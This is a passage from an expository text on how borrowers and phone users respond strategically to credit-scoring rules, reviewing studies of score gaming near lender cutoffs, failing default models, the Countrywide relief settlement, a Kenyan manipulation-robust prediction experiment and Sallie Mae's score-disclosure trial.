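In the subprime tier, nearly nine tenths of the four-year gap appeared in the first year, compared with less than a fifth in the prime tier.

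These gaps overstate the problem, because people who have just moved up into a tier tend to be near the bottom of it. A near-prime buyer who came up from below 620 is more likely to be at 630 than at 670, and a buyer at 630 is riskier than one at 670 even if nobody games their score. When Hu and colleagues compared people with the same current score, those who had just moved up a tier were about 2 percentage points more likely to fall behind within two years. Without that adjustment, the gaps were 8.6 points for subprime, 5.3 for near-prime and 3.0 for prime.

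The smaller gap largely persisted in further checks. It was 1.1 to 1.4 points in a subset of 31,089 buyers for whom the researchers could also account for the size of the loan relative to the home's value. It was about 2 points after they excluded everyone with a bankruptcy on file, whose scores might have jumped only because the bankruptcy was old enough to drop off. For the mortgage alone, the debt that matters most to the mortgage lender, the gap was 0.5 to 0.9 points.

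### What luck alone would produce

Scores rise and fall for reasons that have little to do with lasting habits. Suppose Ann and Ben both have a score of 630 today, but a year ago Ann had 590 and Ben had 630. Ann's current score is more likely than Ben's to reflect good luck. Her score will probably be lower than his next year, and she is probably more likely to default, although neither of them has tried to influence their score. If lenders accept only people at 620 or above, Ann also couldn't have bought a home until her score reached 620.

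A noisy score combined with a cutoff can therefore produce all the main findings: purchases soon after borrowers cross the cutoff, falling scores afterwards, and extra defaults at a given score. Statisticians use the term *mean reversion* for the tendency of unusually high or low values to be followed by more ordinary ones.

Hu and colleagues tried to rule out luck as the whole explanation by accounting for how much each score had risen. If luck alone were responsible, they reasoned, a rise of a given size should predict the same extra delinquency whether or not it moved the person into a new tier. A rise of 100 points went with 0.9 percentage points more delinquency among people who had not crossed into a new tier, and 3.9 to 5.0 percentage points more among those who had. (The paper's introduction mistakenly gives the first effect the opposite sign.) At the average rise, about 10 points,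 crossing made no detectable difference.

The test isn't decisive, because every crosser's score had risen, sometimes by a great deal, while at least a third of the others had falling scores. If luck accounts for a larger share of large rises than of small ones, the relation would be steeper among crossers even if lenders used no cutoffs. A better test would repeat the comparison at scores where lenders do not change their terms, such as 650. If people who had recently passed 650 also defaulted more than their scores predicted, the tiers would explain little of the difference.

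### Where house prices had risen fastest

A better score may be worth more in a housing boom, because buyers may expect prices to keep rising and they need larger loans, on which a lower rate saves more. Luck should not vary with the local housing market, so Hu and colleagues compared the quarter of buyers in cities where prices had grown fastest over three years with the quarter in cities where they had grown slowest.

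Crossing raised the chance of buying by 2.0 percentage points in the slow cities and 2.4 in the fast ones. The extra delinquency among crossers was 1.05 points in the slow cities and 1.9 in the fast ones, a difference that is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. Buyers in the fast cities had also prepared for the purchase differently.

| What buyers did before the purchase | Slowest price growth | Fastest price growth |
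|---|---|---|
| Paid off a personal loan without taking out another | 13.0% | 6.8% |
| Paid off a personal loan and took out another | 3.9% | 7.0% |
| Reduced the number of nearly full cards, with no increase in limits | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Reduced the number of nearly full cards in other ways, including higher limits | 17.7% | 24.0% |

The researchers classify the first and third as prudent and the other two as cosmetic. A higher card limit lowers utilisation without reducing debt, so it resembles Dana's early payment.

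This is the best evidence in the study that some of the behaviour was deliberate. But another plausible explanation is that banks raise card limits and approve new loans more freely where house prices are booming, whether or not customers ask. Many of these places later had the worst falls in prices. Those falls would do most harm to buyers with little equity, and crossers had borrowed slightly more relative to the value of their homes.

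### Waiting, and getting help

Hu and colleagues count both raising a score and waiting until it happens to be high as strategic, and they do not claim to separate the two. They think waiting is less likely, since few people could monitor their scores during most of the study period. But buyers can wait without monitoring their scores. Someone rejected with a score of 610 can apply again six months later, or a broker can call back when the score has recovered.

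Waiting to apply until a score passes the cutoff is not gaming, because the borrower doesn't change any feature. It still changes the distribution map D(θ), because a cutoff at 620 draws in people whose scores are temporarily high. If the cutoff moves to 640, people wait for a higher score, and the mix of luck and lasting quality among applicants changes.

The study has no data on what loan originators, the firms and brokers who arrange mortgages, did to help borrowers raise their scores. One of its three authors describes getting such help from an estate agent when he was new to the United States. On the agent's advice, he took out three one-month loans of $5,000 in succession, using an old car as collateral, and his FICO score rose by more than 140 points to 745. Originators also had a reason to help borrowers stay current on their payments for a short time, because they generally had to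 buy back a loan that missed a payment in its first three months. This incentive fits the finding that buyers' scores peaked one quarter after the purchase, but ordinary mean reversion with a short delay would fit it too.

If originators did much of the gaming, the best-response model becomes more plausible in one respect, because brokers in 2003 knew where the cutoffs were and few of their borrowers did.

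*Know Thyself* (2021) compared states where people first got easy access to free credit reports in 2005 with seven states that already had it. In the states with new access, approvals rose and later delinquencies fell, apparently because people who had overrated their chances stopped applying and people who had underrated them started. Hu and colleagues worry that free, up-to-date scores make it easier for borrowers to doctor them. Some applicants may have used their reports to do this, but on balance the pool of applicants improved.

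### The cost to other borrowers

When a lender charges everyone in a tier the same rate, buyers who belong in that tier pay for the extra defaults of those who don't. Hu and colleagues estimate this cost at 0.24 to 0.38 percentage points a year, or $7,100 to $11,200 over the life of a $100,000 mortgage.

That looks high. Average rates in neighbouring tiers differed by only 0.20 to 0.36 percentage points, and 29 percent of buyers had crossed into a higher tier. If all of them had paid the rate of the tier below, and lenders had used the extra money to lower everyone else's rates, those rates would have fallen by roughly 0.08 to 0.15 points.

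The researchers recommend that lenders look at how a borrower reached a score, for example by requiring it to have been above 620 for some time. This advice doesn't depend on the cosmetic surgery hypothesis. If Ann's score is partly due to luck, her score history helps predict her repayment just as much as if she had gamed it.

### Did people stop at the cutoff?

Among borrowers whose scores crossed into a higher tier, those with larger gains were more likely to buy a home. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence against borrowers raising their scores just enough to reach a cutoff. Each additional 100 points of gain went with a rise of about 4 percentage points in the chance of buying. Gains within a tier made no detectable difference.

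The inference needs a qualification because the calculation holds the current score fixed. For instance, it compares two people who now score 625, one of whom started at 610 and the other at 570. The second has gained more because she started lower, but both are equally far past the cutoff. Exact moves could produce the same pattern if people who raised their scores deliberately make up a larger share of those with large gains.

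For example, suppose 1,000 people have a score of 610 and another 1,000 have a score of 570, with a cutoff of 620. Ordinary fluctuations bring 300 of the first group and 10 of the second to the cutoff, and 3 percent of those who reach it this way buy a home in the next quarter. Another 100 from the first group and 10 from the second deliberately raise their scores to exactly 620, and all of them buy. Among everyone who reaches the cutoff, about 27 percent of those who started at 610 buy, compared with about half of those who started at 570. The share who buy rises with the size of the gain, even though everyone who acted deliberately stopped at the cutoff and far fewer people attempted the larger gain.

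The number of points by which crossers exceeded the cutoff when they bought would be more informative, but it would be imprecise here because the records contain Equifax's score and many lenders used FICO's. The pattern of gains is therefore consistent with borrowers scattering around the cutoff, as in the noisy-response model, but does not rule out borrowers aiming exactly for it. The pattern also comes from comparing people who faced much the same cutoffs, so it cannot be used to estimate how borrowers' scores would shift if lenders changed them.

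### Default models that stopped working

Lenders' behaviour changed a great deal in these years, and so did the meaning of a score. *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) studies securitised subprime mortgages made from 1997 to 2006. It argues that as lenders sold more of their loans to investors, they had more reason to make loans that looked good on the characteristics they reported, even when other information they had, or could have found, suggested a worse borrower.

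Suppose 100 applicants have the same score and the same down payment, but 20 of them are about to lose their jobs, which an interview would reveal. A lender that keeps its loans has good reason to pay for the interviews, and lends only to the other 80, of whom 8 percent default. Investors can't check what a loan officer learned in an interview, so the price they pay for a loan depends only on the score and the down payment. A lender that plans to sell its loans therefore saves money by skipping the interviews and lends to all 100. If 40 percent of the extra 20 default, the overall default rate rises from 8 to 14.4 percent, even though the applicants and their scores are the same.

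In a 2009 version of the paper, Rajan and colleagues report two signs of this. Borrowers' FICO scores and loan-to-value ratios (the loan as a share of the home's value) explained 3 percent of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50 percent in 2006, so lenders were increasingly pricing on those numbers alone. A default model fitted to loans from 1997 to 2000 also predicted too few defaults on loans made from 2001 onwards. The errors were largest for borrowers with low scores, small down payments and little documentation, for whom an interview would have been most useful.

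Falling house prices explain only part of the failure. The model already predicted too few defaults on loans made from 2001 to 2004, when prices were rising. About half of the error remained after the researchers refitted the model over time and allowed for price changes. When they fitted a model to the earliest loans and applied it to loans made in 1999 and 2000, before securitisation was widespread, its errors averaged about zero.

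In November 2007, the rating agency S&P raised its model's predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60 percent, an update that the theory calls retraining. The change came too late for the investors who had relied on the old predictions.

The errors grew gradually as securitisation increased, but this does not show that each lender responded smoothly, because averages across many lenders would look gradual even if each lender had given up interviews overnight. The main change was in the share of loans that lenders sold, rather than in the scoring rule θ, so the study is closer to the problem that Lucas described and cannot be used to estimate the sensitivity ε.

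A model can also fail when nobody is responding to it. In *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, Kiefer and Mayock (2020) studied millions of mortgages from 2004 to 2016. They found that both logistic regression and machine-learning models could be very inaccurate on loans from years they were not trained on. This continued after 2008, when the type of securitisation that Rajan and colleagues studied had nearly disappeared. Kiefer and Mayock attribute the failures to changes over time in how borrowers' characteristics relate to the later events that trigger default. Training on a mix of good and bad years made logistic regression more stable but did little for the machine-learning method they tried.

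Their result means that a lender cannot treat a drop in a model's accuracy as a measure of gaming, but it doesn't refute the securitisation explanation for the early 2000s.

### Borrowers who stopped paying to qualify for relief

The clearest deliberate response in these studies concerns repayment. In October 2008, Bank of America settled lawsuits that state governments had brought against Countrywide, a large mortgage lender it had recently acquired. Inside Mortgage Finance's *States Push BofA's Subprime Mod Settlement as a Model* (2008) reported that the bank agreed with 14 states to modify up to 400,000 mortgages, most of them subprime. The relief was for borrowers who had fallen seriously behind, so a borrower who was up to date could become eligible by stopping payments.

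*Mortgage Modification and Strategic Behavior* (Mayer, Morrison and colleagues, 2014) compared the change in delinquency among Countrywide's borrowers with the change among similar borrowers whom the settlement did not cover. The recession affected both groups, so a difference that appeared at the announcement is probably due to the offer. Countrywide's monthly delinquency rate rose by 0.54 percentage points immediately afterwards, a relative increase of 10 percent. This implies that the rate would otherwise have been a little over 5 percent.

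The increase was largest among the borrowers who were least likely to default otherwise. According to the 2011 version by Mayer and colleagues, these borrowers included people with plenty of unused credit on their cards and people who owed relatively little compared with the value of their homes. The settlement had no effect on payment of debts it did not cover, such as credit cards and second mortgages, according to a passage from the study quoted in Econlib's *Incentives Matter*. People who had run out of money would probably have missed some of those payments too.

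Falling behind on payments is a feature that a borrower can change to qualify for the relief programme, and it is also the outcome that a credit-scoring model is meant to predict. A lender who retrained on data from these months would see more missed payments among people with unused credit and substantial home equity, and might conclude that those characteristics had become weaker signs of safety. That would be wrong for any period without such an offer. As in the biased-coin example, the rule changed the outcomes, and a method that looked only for credit files altered before the loan would miss that change.

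The response was also fast, probably because the settlement was widely reported and borrowers learned of it at about the same time. But only about one in 200 borrowers changed their behaviour in a given month, so by that measure the population moved little. Borrowers went from having no offer to having a generous one in a single step, and the size of that step has no natural unit for expressing ε. Because the comparison includes no offers in between, it can't show whether a slightly less generous one would have drawn in slightly fewer people or almost none.

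## Experiments that change the rule or what people know about it

Data collected under one rule reveal only one value of the distribution map D(θ), and when data from before and after a rule change are compared, the effect of the change can be mistaken for that of a recession or a housing boom. A lender can avoid both problems by randomly assigning applicants in the same week to different rules, so that the groups differ systematically only in the rule.

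Such an experiment also gives a lower bound on the sensitivity ε without any theory of why people respond, because the Wasserstein distance between two groups is never smaller than the difference between their averages. If applicants who face a weight of 0.5 on a feature average two units more of it than applicants who face a weight of 0.4, ε is at least 20. The bound may be too low when everyone faces the same rule, because websites and friends then have more reason to pass on advice about it.

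### A phone app modelled on digital credit

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) describe an experiment of this kind in Kenya in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*. They know of no earlier study that designed a rule to withstand gaming and then tested it on real people. Many Kenyans use *digital credit*, small loans that a lender makes over a mobile phone after scoring how the applicant uses it. Around the time of the experiment, about 27 percent of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. In one reported case, a fraudster spent several months using 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's formula, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

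Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people according to what an app predicted about them. They recruited 1,557 adults with smartphones in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use, such as calls, texts, battery level and location. Every Wednesday the app offered a new challenge with a cash reward. Participants accepted the challenge before seeing which one they had drawn, so its terms could not influence who accepted.

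The challenges came in three types. In a control week, people earned the same amount however they used their phones. A simple challenge paid for one behaviour, for example 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The researchers drew the rate at random from six levels, two of which were deductions. A complex challenge, used only in the last weeks of the study, paid up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that the participant was, say, a high earner. The first two types showed how people respond to rewards, and the third tested rules the researchers had built from those responses.

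### From responses to a rule

Björkegren and colleagues assume that each person has a natural level of every behaviour and that the cost of moving away from it grows with the square of the distance. For one behaviour with natural level n, a reward of β per unit and a cost parameter c, the person chooses the x that maximises

βx − ½c(x − n)².

The best choice is x = n + β/c. The estimated c for calls is 0.48. One rule paid 0.625 cents per call, so the model predicts 0.625/0.48, or about 1.3, extra calls a week. Someone who naturally makes 40 calls a week would make about 41.

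With several behaviours, the formula becomes x = n + C⁻¹β, where β lists the rewards and C is a matrix of costs. The diagonal entries of C are the costs of changing each behaviour, and the off-diagonal entries allow a change in one behaviour to make another easier or harder. The researchers set all the off-diagonal entries to zero because they could not estimate most of them precisely. They took natural behaviour, n, from the control weeks and estimated the costs from how the random rewards changed behaviour.

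Perdomo and colleagues assumed this same response in their simulation on credit records, with 1/c in place of ε, but the Kenyan researchers estimated its strength from real behaviour and let it vary between people. That variation makes gaming harmful, because an identical shift for everyone, as in the simulation, destroys no information.

Suppose an organisation wants to pay people 1 shilling for each call they would naturally make in a week, and the number of natural calls has a standard deviation of 10. A random half of people ignore rewards. The other half make 20 extra calls for each shilling offered per call.

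| Rule | Shillings per call | Typical error in payment (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| Same payment for everyone | 0 | 10.0 |
| Standard rule, fit to natural behaviour | 1.00 | 14.1 |
| Retrained until it is stable | 0.68 | 5.6 |
| Robust rule | 0.59 | 5.4 |

The standard rule does worse than ignoring calls, because it overpays half the population by 20 shillings. The robust rule, which Björkegren and colleagues estimate, minimises the error on the behaviour that the rule itself will produce, so it is performatively optimal if the estimate of how people respond is right. It pays less per call than the stable rule because a lower rate also reduces gaming, an effect that ordinary retraining ignores.

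If the responsive half made 60 extra calls instead of 20, retraining would never settle. It would end up alternating between about 0.13 and 0.87 shillings per call, even though each person's response is linear. Björkegren and colleagues show the same thing in a simulation with three behaviours, in which half the population finds gaming ten times as hard as the other half. After 1,000 rounds, retraining was still switching between a high and a low weight on the behaviour that was easiest to change.

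Gaming can also help the organisation making the payments. If the people it most wants to pay also find gaming easiest, their extra calls identify them, so the robust rule puts more weight on calls.

### Which behaviours people changed

People responded to the simple challenges, and some behaviours changed far more than others. The last column of the table gives 1/c, the predicted change in weekly behaviour for each cent of reward per unit.

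| Behaviour | Estimated cost c | Predicted change per cent of reward |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Calls with people not in the phone's contacts | 1.93 | 0.5 |
| Number of different people who text the user | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Texts are cheap to send, while receiving calls requires someone else's cooperation. More complicated measures, such as how much the number of texts varies from day to day, barely changed. The estimated cost of changing some of them runs into the millions, but the researchers' method pushes weak responses towards zero, so such figures indicate little more than the lack of a clear response.

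For a rule that uses only one behaviour, the last column is also an estimate of ε for a typical participant. The estimate depends heavily on units. Counting texts in hundreds and setting the reward per hundred would reduce 29 to about 0.003. The estimate is also imprecise. A direct comparison that doesn't use the cost model gives a response of 24.5 extra texts for each cent of reward, with a standard error of 16, so the data on texts alone are consistent with no response. The evidence that people responded is much stronger when the researchers test all the behaviours together.

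Paying participants for one behaviour sometimes changed another. When they earned money for missed incoming calls, they also sent more texts, perhaps to ask friends to ring them. Most side effects were too small to detect.

People also differed in how easily they could game the rule. Those who described their technical skills as advanced found it about 9 percent easier on average, but most of the variation was unexplained. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability could change behaviour twice as easily as someone at the 10th. These differences were largest for the behaviours that were easiest to change, which is a second reason for the robust rule to give those behaviours less weight.

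### Hidden and disclosed rules

In the last stage, the researchers compared the robust rules with standard ones that they had fitted to behaviour in the control weeks using LASSO, a regression method that drops weak predictors. They limited every rule to three behaviours. The standard rule for identifying high earners added 0.625 cents for each call made and 0.065 for each text received, and subtracted 0.395 for each text sent. The robust rule added 0.542 cents for each call made, but subtracted only 0.107 for each text sent and another 0.121 for each text sent or received in the evening.

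Some participants learned only which characteristic the app was trying to guess. Others also saw the formula and could use a calculator with sliders to see what different behaviour would earn. The table shows the typical difference between participants' actual pay and what the researchers would have paid if they had known the characteristic, averaged over eight characteristics.

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
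|---|---|---|
| Formula hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosure raised the standard rule's error by 23 percent and the robust rule's error by about 11 percent. The disclosed robust rule's error was 9.3 percent higher than the hidden standard rule's, which is the relevant comparison for an organisation deciding whether to switch rules and publish the new one.

The $0.51 difference between the two disclosed rules is statistically significant, but the $0.19 difference for income alone could easily be due to chance. In a 2023 version of the study, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, the losses from disclosure were 17 and 6 percent, so the direction of the result has been more stable than its size.

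The evidence that disclosure increased error is weaker than the evidence for the robust rule's advantage. Some participants had already earned money for individual behaviours that later appeared in the complex rules, which could have taught them what the app measured. In a 2026 appendix, Björkegren and colleagues exclude these people. When both rules were disclosed, the robust rule still did better, with an error of $4.11 against $4.68 for the standard rule. But the standard rule's error when hidden was now $5.12, with a standard error of $0.45, so disclosure no longer appears to have done any harm.

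The choice of characteristics may also have favoured the robust method. The researchers looked for characteristics for which the two rules differed enough to compare, a criterion they added after registering their plan. They acknowledge that such rules tend to be unusually sensitive to gaming. Even without gaming, the rules for income and intelligence were barely more accurate than paying everyone the same, because phone use explained only about 3 percent of the variation in either.

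### Moves in the wrong direction

When the formula was hidden, people often did the opposite of what it rewarded. Participants who knew only that the app was meant to identify high earners made about 5 fewer calls and sent about 12 more texts than in control weeks, although the rule rewarded more calls and fewer texts. Neither change is statistically significant, but across all the complex rules, 61 percent of the estimated changes were in the wrong direction when the formula was hidden, and 21 percent were both in the wrong direction and statistically significant. Disclosing the formula reduced these shares to about a quarter and 3.5 percent.

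These are changes in averages, so they give some evidence about the kind of mistake people made. If people guessed independently and their errors cancelled out, as in the noisy-response model, the average would still move the right way or hardly move. An average that moves the wrong way suggests that many people had the same mistaken idea, perhaps that people with more money send more texts. The evidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages, because texts and calls appear in several of the rules, so the estimates overlap.

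Disclosure didn't remove all the mistakes. Similarly, participants in the user study by Ebrahimi and colleagues misallocated their effort even when shown an accurate chart of the weights. Ebrahimi and colleagues also prove that such misperceptions can leave a firm either better or worse off than if everyone responded rationally. For example, a lender benefits if people gaming the score waste effort on a feature with little weight, but loses if safe applicants do the same and fall short of the cutoff.

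*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) examines whether it is wise for an "optimistic firm" to use a gaming-resistant rule but keep the details secret. Applicants usually know something about a secret rule, because information leaks and they can learn from who gets approved. The Kenyan results are mildly reassuring for such a firm, since the hidden robust rule was at least as accurate as the hidden standard one. But the participants had only a few weeks to learn the rules, while the fraudster with 30 SIM cards took several months.

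### How far the data support a straight line

The model assumes quadratic costs, which implies that people change their behaviour in proportion to the reward, so the estimated costs can't confirm that they do. Björkegren and colleagues therefore tested this separately in the appendix. They put the rewards for different behaviours on a common scale, pooled the data from the control weeks and simple challenges, and fitted a flexible curve. The response was roughly linear, though weaker for deductions than for payments. That difference is uncertain because few participants faced deductions.

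This is useful evidence against a response that bends sharply over the whole range of rewards, but it could easily miss a jump. Each behaviour had only six reward levels, most of them twice the level below, so any jump between two levels would look like a slope. Pooling could also hide jumps at different points for different behaviours, and the curve was heavily smoothed.

Jumps are plausible in this setting. The researchers asked 171 people, mostly American online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to various rewards. One pointed out that if a call earned more than it cost, they would phone a friend and leave the line open all day. Someone who reasons like this would not respond to the reward until it exceeded the price of a call, and would then call a great deal. If everyone paid the same price, the whole population's behavior would jump at the same reward level, though differences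 between phone plans could smooth the average.

A lender might also be able to estimate responses by asking people to predict them instead of running an experiment. The costs implied by the predictions had a correlation of only 0.30 with those from the experiment. But a rule based on these implied costs would have recovered most of the robust rule's predicted advantage for income, though none of it for intelligence. A lender may need to know only roughly which features are easy to change.

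The complex challenges test the straight line harder, because the researchers could compare actual errors with predictions based on the costs from the simple challenges. For disclosed robust rules, the model predicted an error of $4.02, close to the actual $4.13. For disclosed standard rules, it predicted $7.78, but the actual error was $4.64. People apparently gamed the most vulnerable rules less, or less unevenly, than a straight line implies. They may have found a three-part formula hard to use, or the effort of gaming may have grown faster than the model assumes. Payment limits may also explain some of the gap, since no one could earn less than 50 shillings or more than 1,000, and the model's formula has no such limits.

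Those limits were also the closest thing to a cutoff in the experiment. Between them, each extra call or text changed the payment by the same amount, so people had no reason to aim for a particular total. Digital lenders, by contrast, typically approve people whose predicted score is above a threshold. A participant who knew the exact formula might have stopped at the 1,000-shilling maximum, but average responses can't show whether anyone did.

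Average rewards under the disclosed rules were $3.54 to $3.96 a week, not far below the typical Kenyan digital loan of $4.80. But participants kept the money, while borrowers have to repay a loan with interest, so the experiment probably gave people more reason to game than a single loan of the same size would. A borrower who expects years of larger loans might have even more reason than the participants did. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, people listed qualifying for bigger digital loans among their top five reasons for keeping savings in a mobile account.

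The experiment also covered only a small part of D(θ). For each characteristic, the researchers tried little more than two complex rules, and these generally used different behaviours or quite different weights. The model estimates the responses to all the rules in between by assuming that they are linear.

### Retraining on the estimated response

Björkegren and colleagues used their estimates to simulate retraining a standard rule instead of designing a robust one. For both income and intelligence, the retrained rule came close to the robust rule's accuracy after about four rounds and then got worse. The decline was small for income, but the rule for intelligence eventually became less accurate than it had been before any retraining.

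These simulations improve on the ones with Kaggle records because the strength of the response comes from people who had money at stake, but they still assume the shape of that response. The model greatly overestimated the damage that gaming did to standard rules, so it may also exaggerate how unstable retraining would be. An organisation that stopped after four rounds would have done well in both cases, but it would have needed a way to know when to stop.

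### Showing borrowers their own scores

A second experiment changed what borrowers knew but not the scoring rule. In June 2015 the American student lender Sallie Mae began to show customers their FICO scores on its website. Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman studied 406,994 of its borrowers in *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (2021). Sallie Mae randomly chose about 90 percent of them to receive a quarterly email saying that an updated score was available. The rest could also see their scores but received no emails. The email didn't include the score, but people who followed its link saw it, along with two "reason codes", short explanations of the main factors behind the score.

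Over the first year, 32 percent of those sent emails looked at their score, 8 percentage points more than in the control group. According to a 2019 version of the study by Homonoff and colleagues, the group sent emails was 0.7 percentage points less likely to have an account at least 30 days overdue after a year, a relative difference of 4 percent. Their average FICO score was 0.7 points higher. These effects largely lasted for the two years of the study, and a separate group whose emails stopped after three quarters did just as well a year later.

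If the emails worked only by getting people to look at their scores, the whole effect came from the extra 8 percent who looked. On that assumption, Homonoff and colleagues estimate that looking made those people 9 percentage points less likely to have a late payment and raised their scores by about 8 points. But an email from a lender may remind people to pay a bill even if they never click on the link, and in that case the estimates overstate the effect of seeing a score.

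Most of this looks like improvement rather than gaming, because paying on time raises the score and is also the behaviour the score is meant to predict. A follow-up survey, which only a small share of borrowers answered, suggests that people changed because they had a more accurate idea of their scores, not because they understood the formula better. Those who received emails were less likely to overestimate their scores, but no better at identifying actions that raise a score. The reason codes may have helped some of them, but the researchers found evidence that the codes were not the whole explanation.

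The share of borrowers with subprime scores fell by 0.4 percentage points, more than a uniform shift would probably produce. If 0.2 percent of borrowers had each score near the subprime line and everyone gained 0.7 points, only about 0.14 percent of borrowers would cross it. Either people near the line gained more than average, or the estimates are off by chance. The simpler explanation for larger gains is that borrowers with low scores had more late payments to avoid. They may instead have aimed for the line, but most of them probably didn't know where it was.

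In the notation of performative prediction, θ stayed the same and the population changed, as it did in Colombia when officials learned the poverty formula. In this experiment, random assignment rules out most other explanations. The average change was small, at 0.7 points on a scale of 550, but larger changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. People who learn that their score is better than they thought may become less careful, while those who learn that it is worse may start paying on time.

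The two experiments are hard to combine into a forecast for lending. The Kenyan participants faced rules that changed from week to week and saw some of the formulas, but they had no loan to repay and no cutoff to reach. Sallie Mae's borrowers had real debts and scores that lenders use, but the rule never varied. An experiment could measure D(θ) for credit more directly by randomly assigning applicants to slightly different cutoffs, telling them their cutoff well before they apply, and recording both their scores and their repayment.
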